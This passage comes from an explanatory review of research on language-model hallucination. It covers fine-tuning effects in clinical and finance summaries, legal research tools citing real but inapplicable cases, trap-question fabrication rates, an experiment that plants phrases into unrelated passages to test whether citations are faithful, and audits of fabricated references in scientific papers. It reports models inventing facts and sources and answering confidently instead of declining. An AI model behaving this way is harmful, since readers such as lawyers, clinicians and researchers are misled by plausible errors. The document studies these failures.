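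The researchers removed or replaced the unsupported facts in 100 of these summaries. They then trained one copy of Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than Mistral-7B, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. The copy trained on the originals produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary, compared with 1.55 for the other, and both left out about the same number of key facts. The exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only 20 patients, and the researchers did not test Llama without this training. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when it was given five examples in its prompt instead of being trained. It produced 0.70 hallucinations per summary with original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with none.

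A newer experiment does include the untrained model. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on clinicians' own summaries from the same hospital database. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each summary counted 29 hallucinations before this training and 57 after it. The increase came from unsupported additions, which rose from 21 to 50, including a rise in invented procedures from 2 to 11. Statements that contradicted the notes hardly changed, going from 8 to 7.

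They then tried a different kind of training on the same task. Software flagged unsupported medical terms in the model's summaries, and the model revised them. They then trained the original model to prefer the revised versions to the first drafts. This reduced hallucinations to 15, about half the number without training. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. GPT-5, a far stronger model, made 36 hallucinations on the task without extra training, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily hallucinate less.

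*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides similar evidence from outside medicine. GPT-4o marked the unfaithful passages in a set of summaries, and training models to avoid such passages made their summaries more faithful.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

Organisations often train a model on their own documents in the hope that it will memorise the contents. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects facts the model already knows. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, and classed a fact as known if the model ever answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, without giving it documents to consult.

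The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both halves. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the damage, but then the model doesn't learn those facts.

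Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues report a better remedy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model only on known facts. They then added a penalty for drifting from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, a method called *self-distillation*. This reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

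They also found that the damage depends on what the new facts are about. Teaching a model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the city names with random codes, the damage almost vanished, even with a million new facts. If this result carries over to specialist text, domain training could cause similar mistakes, because new companies and drugs usually have names that resemble existing ones.

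*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training a model on new individuals quickly damaged what it knew about earlier ones, and that mixing old facts back in helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models, after learning new facts, become more likely to give the newly learned answers in unrelated contexts, which resembles template injection.

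These experiments mostly measure wrong answers to short questions. Porwal and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B, another model from 2023, on the documentation of a software library called Lamini, written as 1,260 questions and answers. About 80% of the model's answers to test questions were correct, but the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and almost half of the correct answers contained extra details.

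The model did much worse on the library's individual functions and parameters. When a name gave away its purpose, as `add_data` does, the model usually described it correctly (20 of 23). When the name didn't, the model was right for only 3 of 16. The researchers then described what those three do and asked for their names, and the model got none right. The paper's headline result of 0% for uncommon names therefore comes from three cases. When the model had to choose between similar names, it picked the right one in only 1 of 9 cases, which suggests that it was largely guessing from the names. The researchers didn't test the model before training, so the study can't show whether training made it fabricate more or less.

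### Domain training can also reduce hallucination

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, got nearly the opposite result to Li and Liu with a slightly later version of the same Mistral model. They filtered 5.1 billion words of German medical text from the web, trained three models on it, and blended each one's parameters with those of the original to restore its ability to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers to 216 medical questions before and after this process. The two models with about 7 billion parameters hallucinated less and were overconfident less often afterwards. In the third model, which had 24 billion parameters, errors were rare to begin with and didn't change significantly.

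Training also had side effects. The Mistral model mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12, and both smaller models became wordier. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and if it misses fabrications that sound professional, some of the apparent improvement could come from fabrications becoming harder to detect. But both models also got better at multiple-choice medical questions, where sounding professional doesn't help. The Mistral model's average score rose from 50% to 56%.

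Comparisons between unrelated models are harder to interpret because they don't separate the effect of medical training from the models' many other differences. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), the median general-purpose model avoided hallucination 76.6% of the time and the median medical model only 51.3%, although their ordinary accuracy was similar. But reviewers in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* preferred a small medical model for factuality in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%.

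The before-and-after studies conflict less than they seem to. Doll and colleagues trained their models on billions of words of real text and tested their medical knowledge. Li and Liu trained theirs on about a thousand synthetic examples and tested whether it would stick to a passage. A model can know more about a field and still be more likely to add things a document doesn't contain. Blending the parameters may also have protected Doll and colleagues' models, though Kaplan and colleagues found that other ways of keeping a model's parameters close to their original values prevented much less damage than self-distillation.

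### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

None of these studies measured how often readers catch errors before and after domain training, so they offer only indirect evidence. When Seethakantha and colleagues trained their model on clinicians' summaries, clinicians rated its writing as more fluent (4.53 out of 5, up from 4.05) and more coherent, but less consistent with the notes (3.03, down from 4.08). A patient who sees only the summary would notice the better writing but couldn't detect the extra errors.

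Other errors fit the field so well that even a careful reader wouldn't notice them. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on reports of operations to remove blood clots from the brain. Four fine-tuned models hallucinated in 23% to 25% of cases. About 45% of these errors named the wrong side of the body, and another 31% misidentified the reopened blood vessel. Both "left" and "right" are plausible in such a report, so a reader can catch the wrong one only by checking the original report or the scan. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning caused these errors, because it doesn't compare the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning.

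Using a specialist model to check answers may not help either. In *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark for detecting medical hallucinations, general-purpose models did better than medically trained ones, and false answers closer in meaning to the truth were harder to detect.

Li and Liu suggest that larger models might keep more of their restraint after training, but might also invent revenue figures that suit the particular company, which would be harder to catch than one default value.

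If training makes errors harder to catch, how much that matters depends on how many errors the model then makes. Suppose a reader catches half of the 29 errors that Seethakantha and colleagues' model made before training, and so misses 14.5. After training on clinicians' summaries, the model made 57 errors, and the reader would have to catch about 75% of them to miss no more than before. After training on the corrected summaries, it made 15, and the reader would have to catch only about 3%.

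## Which errors remain when a model answers from retrieved documents?

Unlike domain training, retrieval leaves a model's parameters unchanged and changes what the model reads before it answers. A typical retrieval system works in five steps, each of which can fail in a different way. Suppose a bank employee asks such a system for a retailer's 2025 revenue, which the retailer's annual report lists as USD 2.9 billion.

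The system has already *split* its documents into short passages, sometimes of only about 100 tokens. A split can separate a table from its column headings, leaving a passage with two revenue figures and no years. The system has also *indexed* the passages, usually by computing an embedding for each. The 2024 and 2025 reports use almost the same words, so their embeddings may be almost identical. When the question arrives, the system *retrieves* the passages that match it best. It could fetch the 2024 report, which gives revenue of 2.6 billion. The language model then *generates* an answer from the question and the passages. Even with the right passage, it might give the revenue of the largest division as the total. Finally, the system *cites* its sources, and might attach the correct 2.9 billion to a press release that doesn't include total revenue.

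Li and Liu's finance-trained models invented stock figures, but the wrong figures in this example are real ones from the right company. A plausibility check that accepts the correct 2.9 billion will therefore accept 2.6 billion too. A reader who opens the cited passage will find 2.6 billion there, and will catch the error only by noticing that the passage comes from the wrong year.

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool that answers from a database of genuine cases, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision of a federal court in Virginia. Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion, which is unpublished and hardly notable. The researchers suspect that the search matched on words, because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short text contains "judge" nine times. The model then wrote an answer that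 treated Wilgarten as a real judge.

### The legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised Lexis+ AI as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the answer about Judge Wilgarten would meet that standard because the link leads to a real case. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested such claims by putting 202 queries to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered the queries publicly beforehand so that they couldn't drop the ones the tools handled well.

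Eighty of the queries were general legal research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that differed between jurisdictions or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

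The researchers scored the answers by hand. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, but a true answer that only partly addressed the question still counted as correct. They then checked whether the cited sources supported the correct answers, and labeled those without that support misgrounded. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinated, while refusals and uncited answers counted as incomplete. A colleague who hadn't seen the original labels rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

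GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the queries, Westlaw on 33%, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on about 17% each.

Retrieval may reduce hallucinations less than these rates suggest. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing. The commercial tools also gave incomplete answers more often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, did so for 62% of the queries. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly 50% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues conclude that when the two Thomson Reuters tools respond, their answers are not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

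Answer length also matters, because a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained an error. Length could therefore explain around half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

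All of these figures come from testing early 2024 products on deliberately difficult questions. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and the researchers don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use.

### Bad searches and bad reading

Because the tools list the documents they retrieved, Magesh and colleagues could work out likely causes for each hallucinated answer. Many answers had more than one likely cause.

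| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI often searched badly. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked about certain deadlines in bankruptcy cases, it described a case about deadlines in tax court.

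Westlaw more often found useful documents and misread them, an error that a better search engine would do little to prevent. It reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online world *Second Life*, but the cited passage only describes an announcement by the company that ran the game. It also cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as support for the opposite of what the court had decided.

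Westlaw also described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The researchers think this outright invention came from a real 1996 bankruptcy case among the retrieved documents.

### Why a real citation may be worse than an invented one

A quick database search exposes an invented case but not a misgrounded citation, which Magesh and colleagues consider potentially more dangerous.

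In one example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the old standard. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court has overturned, and LexisNexis's own citation service marked it with a positive symbol, so a lawyer could confirm all of this and still rely on the outdated standard.

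In other answers, Westlaw repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without naming the cases. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the citations left their rules in the answer and removed the case names that would have let readers discover the error.

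Magesh and colleagues measured how often the tools err, but did not test whether lawyers notice. Lawyers don't always check even that a cited case exists, since courts have punished some for filing briefs with cases that ChatGPT invented. A lawyer who plans to build an argument on a case will probably read it, which would immediately expose the mistake about *Robers*. The *Casey* error is harder to catch because *Reynolds* does describe the standard.

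### What faithfulness leaderboards count

Legal answers take experts hours to score, so most published error rates come from automatic tests. Vectara, a retrieval software company, runs a well-known public ranking of models. It has tracked hallucination rates since 2023 with a detection model called HHEM, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Vectara has since introduced a larger and harder set of documents to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores on the new set can't be compared with older ones, because a higher rate may only reflect the harder documents.

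Tamber and colleagues also introduced FaithJudge, in which a language model looks for unfaithful content using annotated examples. It covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of unfaithful content ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen 2.5 72B, with GPT-4o at 15.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

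On these leaderboards, a claim is an error if the supplied document doesn't support it, whether or not the claim is true. An out-of-date document therefore can't raise the error rate, and neither can a bad search, because the models received the documents directly. The Lexis+ AI answer about *Casey* might have passed, because the retrieved case describes the standard. The rates also include only the errors that the automatic judge catches.

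### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids the need for a judge by generating the documents from a database of made-up people, organisations and facts. A program fills in templates from the database without using a language model, so the correct answer to every question is known in advance. Some questions are traps that ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer to a trap question is an invention, and a model's fabrication rate is the share of these questions it gets wrong.

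Roig tested 35 openly available models with documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Models that could handle more also received 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Each setup ran eight times at each of four *temperatures*, settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The tests used 172 billion tokens in total, nearly all of them in the documents the models read. The table gives each model's fabrication rate at the temperature where that rate was lowest.

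| Trap questions answered with an invention | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Average of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 24% | 27% | 39% |

The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions even with the shortest documents. Longer documents usually raised that rate, but the increase was small up to 128,000 tokens, and 7 of the 26 models tested at that length invented answers less often than they had at 32,000. The rate rose sharply at 200,000 tokens. Roig stresses that no model stayed below 10% at that length, but this is partly because five of the seven models that had done so with the shortest documents were not tested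 there.

The collapse of GLM 4.6 seems reliable, because *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which introduced the method, had already reported a jump from 10.2% to 78.6% for that model. But it also reported a rate of 40.9% for Qwen3 Next 80B at 32,000 tokens, compared with 7.0% in the larger study. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or different questions, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the rate for any single model.

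Larger models did not consistently invent fewer answers. Llama 3.1 invented answers to 40% of the trap questions with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not guarantee a low fabrication rate either. At its most accurate setting, the 70-billion version answered 90% of ordinary single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. Setting the temperature to zero, which many developers do in the hope of more factual answers, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47% of the setups.

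Two models appear both in this study and on the FaithJudge poster, and their ranking reverses between the two. Llama 3.3 70B does better than Qwen 2.5 72B on faithfulness (16.4% against 20.7%, where lower is better) but far worse on the traps (41.7% against 21.4%). A buyer who looked at only one of these measures could easily pick the wrong model for the job.

### How often the answer is missing

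A fabrication rate of 25% on trap questions doesn't mean that a quarter of all answers are invented. The overall rate also depends on how often the documents lack the answer:

P(wrong) = P(missing) × P(wrong | missing) + P(present) × P(wrong | present)

Suppose a model answers wrongly 25% of the time when the retrieved documents lack the answer and, say, 5% of the time when they contain it. If the answer is missing for 5% of questions, 6% of all answers will be wrong. If a worse search raises the missing share to 55%, the same model will give wrong answers 16% of the time.

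It is plausible for retrieved passages to lack the information needed for a definite answer in 55% of cases. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in standard tests, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify the cases after it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 hard examples. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the cases lacked sufficient information. Some gaps are subtle. For example, a passage stating that Ali lives in Paris doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

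The researchers then compared how several models from 2024 answered with and without retrieved passages. Retrieval raised the number of correct answers, but it also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34% to 31%.

Part of this drop in refusals is intended, since a model that has been given the answer should stop declining. More worryingly, when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer where they should have declined, particularly when a question required several steps. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. That would fit evidence from studies of models' internal workings that familiar names can switch off a refusal, though this study didn't examine those workings.

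A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would lose correct answers as well as wrong ones, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes the passages supplied one fact they were missing, and sometimes a yes-or-no question gave them an even chance of being right. A careful reader who checks answers against the passages may also reject these correct answers, since the passages don't support them.

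Joren and colleagues combined two signals, the model's own confidence and an automatic judgement of whether the passages were sufficient, and had the model decline to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

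### When the citation comes after the answer

A citation appears to show where a claim came from. In some systems it can't, because they write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. Other systems give the model the documents first, and it writes the answer and citations together. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, examined whether these citations reflect the documents the model actually used.

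Researchers tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere built for retrieval, on 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with about five citations. The researchers then took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of an unrelated passage, and asked the question again.

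When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for instance, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added Weathers's name to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it made no sense. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon article.

When the phrase went into a random passage like this one, the model cited the doctored text in 12% of the cases where it repeated its original claim (116 of 936). The rate was 57% (273 of 476) for passages that were relevant to the question but not previously cited by the model, and 55% for passages the model had cited for a different claim.

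The paper's summary claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates this result. The 57% measures how often the model was misled by one kind of planted text, not the share of ordinary citations with the same fault. It is also unclear whether a relevant passage with the right name added is a bad source. If an article about *Rocky* ends with the words "Carl Weathers", a person might take that as a hint too. When the model received only a doctored passage, it still produced the original claim in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited.

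The Nixon article is a more convincing case because nothing in it connects Weathers to the film. This suggests that the model sometimes cites a passage just because it contains the right words. Wallat and colleagues infer that the model draws its answer from memory and then looks for matching text, but they acknowledge they can't observe this directly. In the *Rocky* example, the model could also have taken the answer from the two genuine sources and added the third by mistake.

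A citation added afterwards does no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, as long as the document supports the claim. It can mislead that reader when the document only mentions the right words. Anyone who opens the Nixon article will see the problem at once, but it takes more careful reading to notice that a long article about the *Rocky* films names Weathers without giving his role. The experiment suggests that the model cites irrelevant text more readily when the rest of the document fits the question.

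### Fewer errors, of a different kind

Retrieval probably lowers the error rate when the search finds the right document. The evidence for this is reasonably good for Lexis+ AI and weak for the Thomson Reuters tools. When the search returns related text that doesn't contain the answer, retrieval can do harm by leading the model to guess when it would otherwise have said "I don't know."

Retrieval changes the kind of error more clearly than the rate. Command-R+ never cited a document outside the five it had been given. Lexis+ AI links its citations to real documents, though Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that the system had cited cases from 2025. Invented sources become less common, and most of the remaining errors involve real material that the system has misread, misapplied or attached to the wrong claim. A reader who judges only by names, dates and style will see almost no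 sign of these errors.

But a reader can check a cited answer against its source. If GPT-4 states a legal rule without a source, a lawyer who doubts it has to search the whole of the law. A citation narrows the search to one document. Reading the cited decision exposes both errors that the researchers quote, about *Robers* and *Second Life*, and the list of retrieved documents allowed them to diagnose many of the others. They still see these tools as valuable for starting legal research, provided that lawyers check the key claims.

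The hallucination rates determine how carefully a lawyer must check answers to preserve the benefit. Suppose a lawyer misses 20% of GPT-4's hallucinated answers, leaving 8.6 undetected per 100 queries. With Lexis+ AI, the same lawyer could miss half of the hallucinated answers and still be slightly better off. With Westlaw, whose answers take the longest to check, missing 27% would eliminate the gain.

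## How well are false references caught?

Readers can usually find out whether a cited scientific paper exists by searching for its title, which takes under a minute and needs no judgement. This makes references the best test case for how easily fabrications can be detected. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call science arguably the best-case domain for catching fabrications, since it has large indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. A revenue figure in a company memo has no comparable index, so if false references get through, false figures probably get through more often.

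A reference can fail in several ways, and a check that exposes one failure may miss another.

| What is wrong | A check that exposes it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| No such work exists | Searching for the title | Judging whether the reference looks plausible |
| The work exists, but its authors, year or other details are wrong | Comparing each detail with a database record | Searching for the title |
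| The work exists, but doesn't support the claim | Reading the work | Comparing each detail with a database record |

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, points out that even a source that supports a claim may be out of date or concern the wrong patients.

The categories in the first two rows of the table overlap, because models build false references out of real parts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives examples from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One reference lists nine power engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives it an invented title, so a title search exposes the reference as false. Another passes a title search because it gives the real title of a paper on reasoning tests, but it omits two authors, adds one and names the wrong conference.

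A reader who checks only whether a reference's link opens can miss a fabrication. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) looked at 33 invented papers for which OpenAI's GPT-4o had supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. In 21 cases, the DOI worked but led to an unrelated article.

### Counting papers that don't exist

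Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The researchers matched titles against two large databases, used a language model to remove references to websites and other non-academic sources, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

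Some references still had no match, but that was also true before ChatGPT, because software misreads some titles and databases lack some works. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any individual reference as false. They treat the share without a match before 2023 as a baseline and count only the increase. They estimate it with a regression, but the idea is simple:

false references in a month ≈ (u − u₀) × N

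Here u is the share of that month's references without a match, u₀ is the baseline share, and N is the number of references. If u₀ were 1.5% and u were 1.9%, a month with a million references would contain about 4,000 false ones, though nobody could tell which ones they were.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to December, the four archives would have gained 146,932 false references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only a 10% sample of papers.

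This method attributes the whole rise in the unmatched share after 2022 to language models, though some of it could have other causes, such as a shift towards sources that databases cover badly. However, the excess is larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-written text, as one would expect if models caused it. The method also misses some false references, which makes the estimate too low. It counts a real title with invented authors as real, and does the same for an invented title that several papers cite, because Google Scholar then lists it.

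Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of false entries in the index that makes references easy to check. Ansari describes a false reference in a NeurIPS paper that also appears in an early version of an unrelated preprint, and suspects that a model learned it from the preprint.

A second large audit found far fewer false references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found a reference to a nonexistent paper in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one of every 458 from 2025 and one of every 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools, reports a total of 4,046 false references in 2,810 papers.

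At that average of 1.4 per affected paper, about 0.008% of the references that Topaz and colleagues checked in 2025 papers were false. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive, 0.27%, is more than 30 times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from which references were checked. Topaz and colleagues checked only those with a PubMed identifier, 77% of the total, according to the text of their letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to one was checked only if it carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues also estimated how many of the references they flagged were false, but not how many false references they missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Their count is therefore better evidence of growth than of the total number of false references.

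### Rare errors and false alarms

Software that looks for false references faces the opposite danger of flagging real ones. When false references are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in surveys of AI research were false. A re-audit of 50 surveys from their source files put the rate at about 0.14% and attributed the earlier figure to the way the software had extracted and classified references. At 0.14%, 10,000 references contain 14 false ones. A detector that caught all 14 but wrongly flagged 1% of the real references would raise about 114 alarms, only 12% of them correct.

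In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three series of language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references whose titles had no close match in the databases. The researchers checked these by hand and found false references in only 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers had at least one false reference. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search concentrated on references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

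In their data, what a checker catches depends on the criterion. About 5% of the papers with a single flagged reference contained a false one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. An organiser who investigated only papers with at least four flags would have 77 to check, but would miss 236 of the 295 papers containing false references. False references are usually scattered thinly among real ones, a pattern Zhao and colleagues also found in the archives.

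### Checks that nobody made

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the false references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there. These figures may look like measurements of how hard false references are to spot, but they mostly reflect how rarely anyone checks. The probability of catching an error has two parts:

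P(caught) = P(checked) × P(caught | checked)

If journals removed 14.7% of false references, they may have looked up about 15% of all references and caught every false one among them. It is hard to believe that they looked up every reference and missed most of the false ones, since a title search takes a minute. Authors may also have dropped some references while revising for other reasons.

arXiv's moderators don't systematically audit reference lists. They stop some false references only because the manuscripts they reject for other reasons tend to contain more of them. By August 2025, the rate was 2.2% in rejected manuscripts, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones.

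The evidence from NeurIPS is similar. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers and found 100 false references in 53 of them, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari sorted the references into 66 complete inventions, 27 mixtures of real and false details, and 7 others. A reader could doubt some of them without checking a database, such as a paper by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another by "Firstname Lastname" with a note that its address was still to be updated.

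Ansari explains the reviewers' failure differently, arguing that each false reference combined several kinds of deception and so got past several checks at once. But the coding procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, which nearly guaranteed that all 100 would be "compound". The study also contains no false references that reviewers caught, so it can't show which features helped these 100 go undetected.

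Publishers have been slow to act on false references in published papers. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

### Famous authors and obscure subjects

The false references that Topaz and colleagues found were mostly good imitations. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes them as specific to the topic, correctly formatted and plausibly dated, with the names of real researchers.

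Zhao and colleagues measured part of this resemblance. Authors named in false references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher, so models do invent some names. When the names did match, they belonged to people with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were also more common in false references, by 6.4 percentage points. A model seems to fill in an author the way the finance-trained models filled in a revenue figure, by choosing something typical of the context. The familiar names will reassure a reader who relies on plausibility, and they give prominent researchers credit for work that doesn't exist.

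False references imitate real ones imperfectly. In many fields the last author of a paper is usually the most senior, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in false references, which also listed fewer authors. These differences show up across thousands of references, but would hardly make a reader suspicious of any one of them.

Models invent more references about subjects that fewer people have written about. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders, with two reviews for each. It invented 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), the least studied of the three. Among the references to real works, only 10 of 34 on body dysmorphic disorder were free of errors, compared with 41 of 64 on depression. (The abstract gives the first figure as 20 of 34,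 which doesn't fit the detailed results.)

These differences are large, but they rest on six texts. The statistical tests treat references in the same text as independent, which they aren't, so the result looks firmer than it is. Comparisons within a disorder were also inconsistent. For binge eating disorder, a specialised question about digital treatments raised the share of invented references from 17% to 46%, but for body dysmorphic disorder the share fell from 32% to 24%.

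Other studies give partial support. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields and could not confirm 27% of their references on language technology and AI and 50% on structural engineering, which has fewer openly available papers. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, report that chatbots made fewer errors on more heavily cited topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, but the relationship was significant only for the oldest version of ChatGPT. All their topics came from papers with at least 100 citations, so none was really obscure.

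If the pattern holds, errors are most common where readers are least able to recognise them. Someone who knows the literature on depression may notice an unfamiliar title, but few people know the literature on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder well enough to do that.

### Does search replace invented works with near misses?

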